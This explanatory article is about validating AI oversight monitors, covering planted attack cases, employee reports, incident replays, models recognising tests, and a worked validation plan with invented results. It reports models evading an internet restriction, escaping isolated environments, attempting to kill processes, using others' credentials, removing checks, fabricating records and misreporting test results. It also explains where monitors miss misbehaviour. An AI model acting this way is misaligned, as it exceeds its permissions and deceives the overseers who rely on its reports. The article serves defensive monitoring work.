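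Asking a monitor for evidence also changes its verdicts. In AutoMonitor-Bench, instructing the monitor to quote the passage that showed the misbehaviour reduced misses on safety and permission violations but sharply increased false alarms, perhaps because a monitor looking for a passage to quote usually finds one. It helped little with sycophancy, where no single passage may show the fault. The same difficulty arises with the chatbot that keeps a tired user talking, since every sentence the monitor could quote is friendly. For such faults, the instructions should allow the monitor to cite a sequence of messages.

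### Planted cases

Before a new model is in use, planted cases may be the only way to estimate a monitor's recall, since nobody has seen how that model would misbehave. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the planted cases resemble real ones.

*Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) found that a monitor OpenAI had once used in production missed between 0.2% and 23.0% of planted attacks on the same set of tasks, depending on how the researchers produced the transcripts. If that monitor had caught 90 real cases, OpenAI could honestly publish an estimate that it had missed none, based on the lower rate, or about 27, based on the higher one.

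The transcripts can also contain signs of how people made them. In some, the agent's reasoning mentioned a "side task" that appeared nowhere in the instructions shown to the monitor. An agent outside the experiment would have no reason to use that phrase, so a monitor could score well by detecting it instead of the intended behaviour.

Griffin and colleagues conclude that a company needs a separate argument for why its results on planted cases are evidence about real ones. Getting similar results from several sets of planted cases isn't enough, because all the sets may be too easy. Miss rates on the simplest transcripts were 0.5% or less, and the researchers worked for several weeks before they found harder ones. The problem affects published figures, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all reported tests of this general kind in recent system cards.

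A team can compare its own planted cases with human-reviewed agent transcripts, such as those in METR's MALT dataset (2025). If a monitor does much better on the planted cases, they are probably too easy or contain a cue.

### What the companies publish

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, assesses the public evidence on OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitoring of their internal agents. It concludes that outsiders can't judge from this evidence how well either system works. As far as GovAI knew, no other company had published anything about checking its agents' work after the fact.

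Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag planted cases, but not how many of those cases make it through the later filters to a person. The published rate could therefore be well above the share the whole system catches.

GovAI argues that OpenAI's perfect score on employee reports gives outsiders little information if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose agents misbehave 200 times, 100 times obviously and 100 times subtly. The monitor catches all the obvious cases and 20 of the subtle ones, so its recall is 60%. If employees report 30 obvious cases and no subtle ones, the monitor will have flagged every reported case, and its recall will appear to be 100%. Employee reports would give a fair estimate only if employees were as likely to notice the cases the monitor misses as the ones it catches.

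Employee reports are worth collecting, even though a perfect score on them proves little. If the monitor misses a reported case, the team has a real example with no artificial cues and can look for others like it.

GovAI recommends that companies publish five things:

1. The share of agents' output that they monitor, for each type of deployment
2. The share of planted cases that reach a reviewer
3. The share of those that the reviewer escalates
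4. The time between an attack and its detection
5. Evidence that the planted cases resemble real attacks (GovAI asks companies to ensure this, and outsiders would need the evidence to check it)

Gaps in coverage are easy to overlook because a test that hands transcripts directly to the monitor can't detect them. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), METR found in a pilot assessment that Anthropic's internal monitoring covered no traffic outside Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and missed all calls to subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for part of a job. Even a perfect monitor would have missed a planted case in either area, so at least some planted cases should start where the agents work and pass through the whole system.

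### Replaying incidents

An incident replay tests whether current monitors would have caught past misbehaviour. Because the misbehaviour is real, a replay avoids some of the problems with planted cases. OpenAI published two replays in 2026, both of which it ran itself.

The July replay involved a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it took unwanted actions that OpenAI's earlier tests had not revealed. In one case, it got around a restriction on internet access and posted its results publicly on GitHub, although its instructions were to post only on Slack. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reads whole runs instead of single actions.

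OpenAI tested its new safeguards by running the model again in a small set of environments where it had misbehaved. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports, without giving counts, that the safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before and that every action they missed was of low severity. OpenAI had used the observed failures to design the new tests and safeguards, so this was mostly a check on known mistakes rather than new ones.

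The "low severity" verdict is also debatable. In one of the missed cases, the model ran a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it took effect, so the result was minor, but what the model tried to do was more serious. A labelling guide should specify whether severity depends on the result or the attempted action before anyone sees the monitor's misses.

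A model doesn't always behave the same way when rerun, and OpenAI acknowledges that its reconstruction of the environments was imperfect. If the model behaves well the second time, the monitor should not flag it. People therefore have to label each new run instead of reusing the label from the original incident.

In its October replay, OpenAI applied its expanded monitors to behaviour recorded during the July attack on Hugging Face. NDTV Profit reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes this warning would have given its staff time to step in before the models reached outside services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. Diario TI notes that nobody had published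 an independent check of the result.

The replay is good evidence that the monitors can detect that attack. It doesn't test the original failure, which was that nobody had turned the monitors on for those evaluations. It also doesn't show how the monitors distinguish a real attack from permitted work. Agents in a cybersecurity evaluation are supposed to break into things, so a monitor that flagged every such evaluation would have passed the replay too. OpenAI could rule this out by replaying harmless runs of the same evaluation and publishing how many produced an alert.

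The escape that OpenAI's monitors caught during training in September is stronger evidence in one respect, because nobody knew in advance that it would happen. But it is a single success, and any escapes that no monitor detected wouldn't appear in the record.

### When a model recognises a test

A model can behave differently when it recognises that someone is testing it. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research worked with OpenAI to test whether models secretly pursue goals of their own. Apollo reported that the models' growing ability to recognise the tests made the results harder to interpret.

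In a later study, OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests therefore made these models look worse than they were, although one might expect a model to behave better when it recognises a test. The models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing them.

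A monitor can also learn to recognise tests instead of misbehaviour, because misbehaving transcripts often come from test environments and harmless ones from ordinary traffic. Signs of a test include an obviously invented company name, or the agent writing "this looks like a test" in its chain of thought. As with role-play, the team should include harmless runs from the test environments and any confirmed misbehaviour from real traffic.

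OpenAI tries to make its tests more realistic by taking real conversations, removing identifying details, and having different models continue them from the same point. For agents, another language model simulates the tools' replies, using a snapshot of the code and a record of the original tool calls. Inconsistencies in these replies can still reveal that the environment is artificial, and a newer model may detect some that an older one did not. OpenAI therefore has to keep checking that test results predict behaviour in real use.

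OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors, which change a task repeatedly until the monitored model misbehaves. Models tested this way have used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and invented replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI can then test whether its safeguards detect these actions. The transcripts may be more natural than ones written to order because the model chooses how to misbehave, but the auditor's changes may have made the situation unlikely.

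### A validation plan for one monitor

The invoicing company now has a reasoning monitor that looks for agents misleading their users. Before testing it, the team fixes the threshold and lists the shortcuts it suspects the monitor uses: disabled tests, the phrase "all tests pass", and signs that a run came from a test environment. The results below are invented.

| Test | Result | What it could reveal |
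|---|---|---|
| 100 sets of the four versions described above | Flags 92 misleading runs, 38 in which the agent disabled tests and said so, and 4 of the other 200 | A reaction to disabled tests instead of false reports |
| 100 runs with kinds of misleading report that nobody used when writing the policy | Flags 54 | Poor recall on unfamiliar misbehaviour |
| 300 difficult harmless runs | Flags 18 | The false alarms that reviewers are likely to see |
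| The 100 misleading runs from the first test, with signs of a test environment removed | Flags 71, down from 92 | Planted cases that are too easy |
| Reasons given for the 92 correct flags | 74 identify the false report | Correct verdicts that rest on something else |
| 40 planted runs started in the live system | 36 flagged, 30 reach a reviewer, 27 escalated | Gaps in coverage and losses after the monitor |
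| Three recorded incidents and 30 harmless runs of the same tasks | Flags all 3 incidents and 9 harmless runs | A reaction to the kind of task |

The headline recall of 92% would be a poor summary of this monitor. Recall drops to 71% on the same misleading runs without the artificial signs, and to 54% on unfamiliar kinds of misleading runs. In the live test, the system as a whole scored 27 out of 40, or 68%, but with only 40 runs the true figure could be between about 52% and 80%.

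The monitor wrongly flags 6% of the difficult harmless runs. If 1,000 of the company's 200,000 daily transcripts resemble these runs, they will produce 60 false flags a day, and the reviewers can read only 100 flags in total. The monitor is probably reacting to disabled tests even when the agent reports them honestly, since 38 of its flags were on such reports. The team can add a sentence to the policy saying that switching off a test isn't misleading if the agent clearly tells the user. It should then test the new policy on fresh sets of four and check that the monitor still catches agents that switch off tests without telling the user.

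The planted runs in the live test must not be able to damage real systems, and somebody outside the review team should keep a list of them so that no one shuts down a customer's service over an invented incident. The reviewers shouldn't know which cases are planted until they have given their verdicts. The team should also record when each reviewer opened the case, because a correct verdict can still come too late.

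All these tests use misbehaviour that somebody has already imagined or seen, so the company also needs to audit a sample of unflagged traffic. A sample of practical size can set only a loose upper limit on how much misbehaviour the monitor misses.

The 46 misses on unfamiliar kinds of misleading report need the most work. Someone should read them and decide whether the policy fails to cover them or the monitor failed to detect the evidence. Once the team has revised the policy to cover them, the next test needs misleading reports of a kind nobody on the team has used, ideally written by people who haven't seen the policy.
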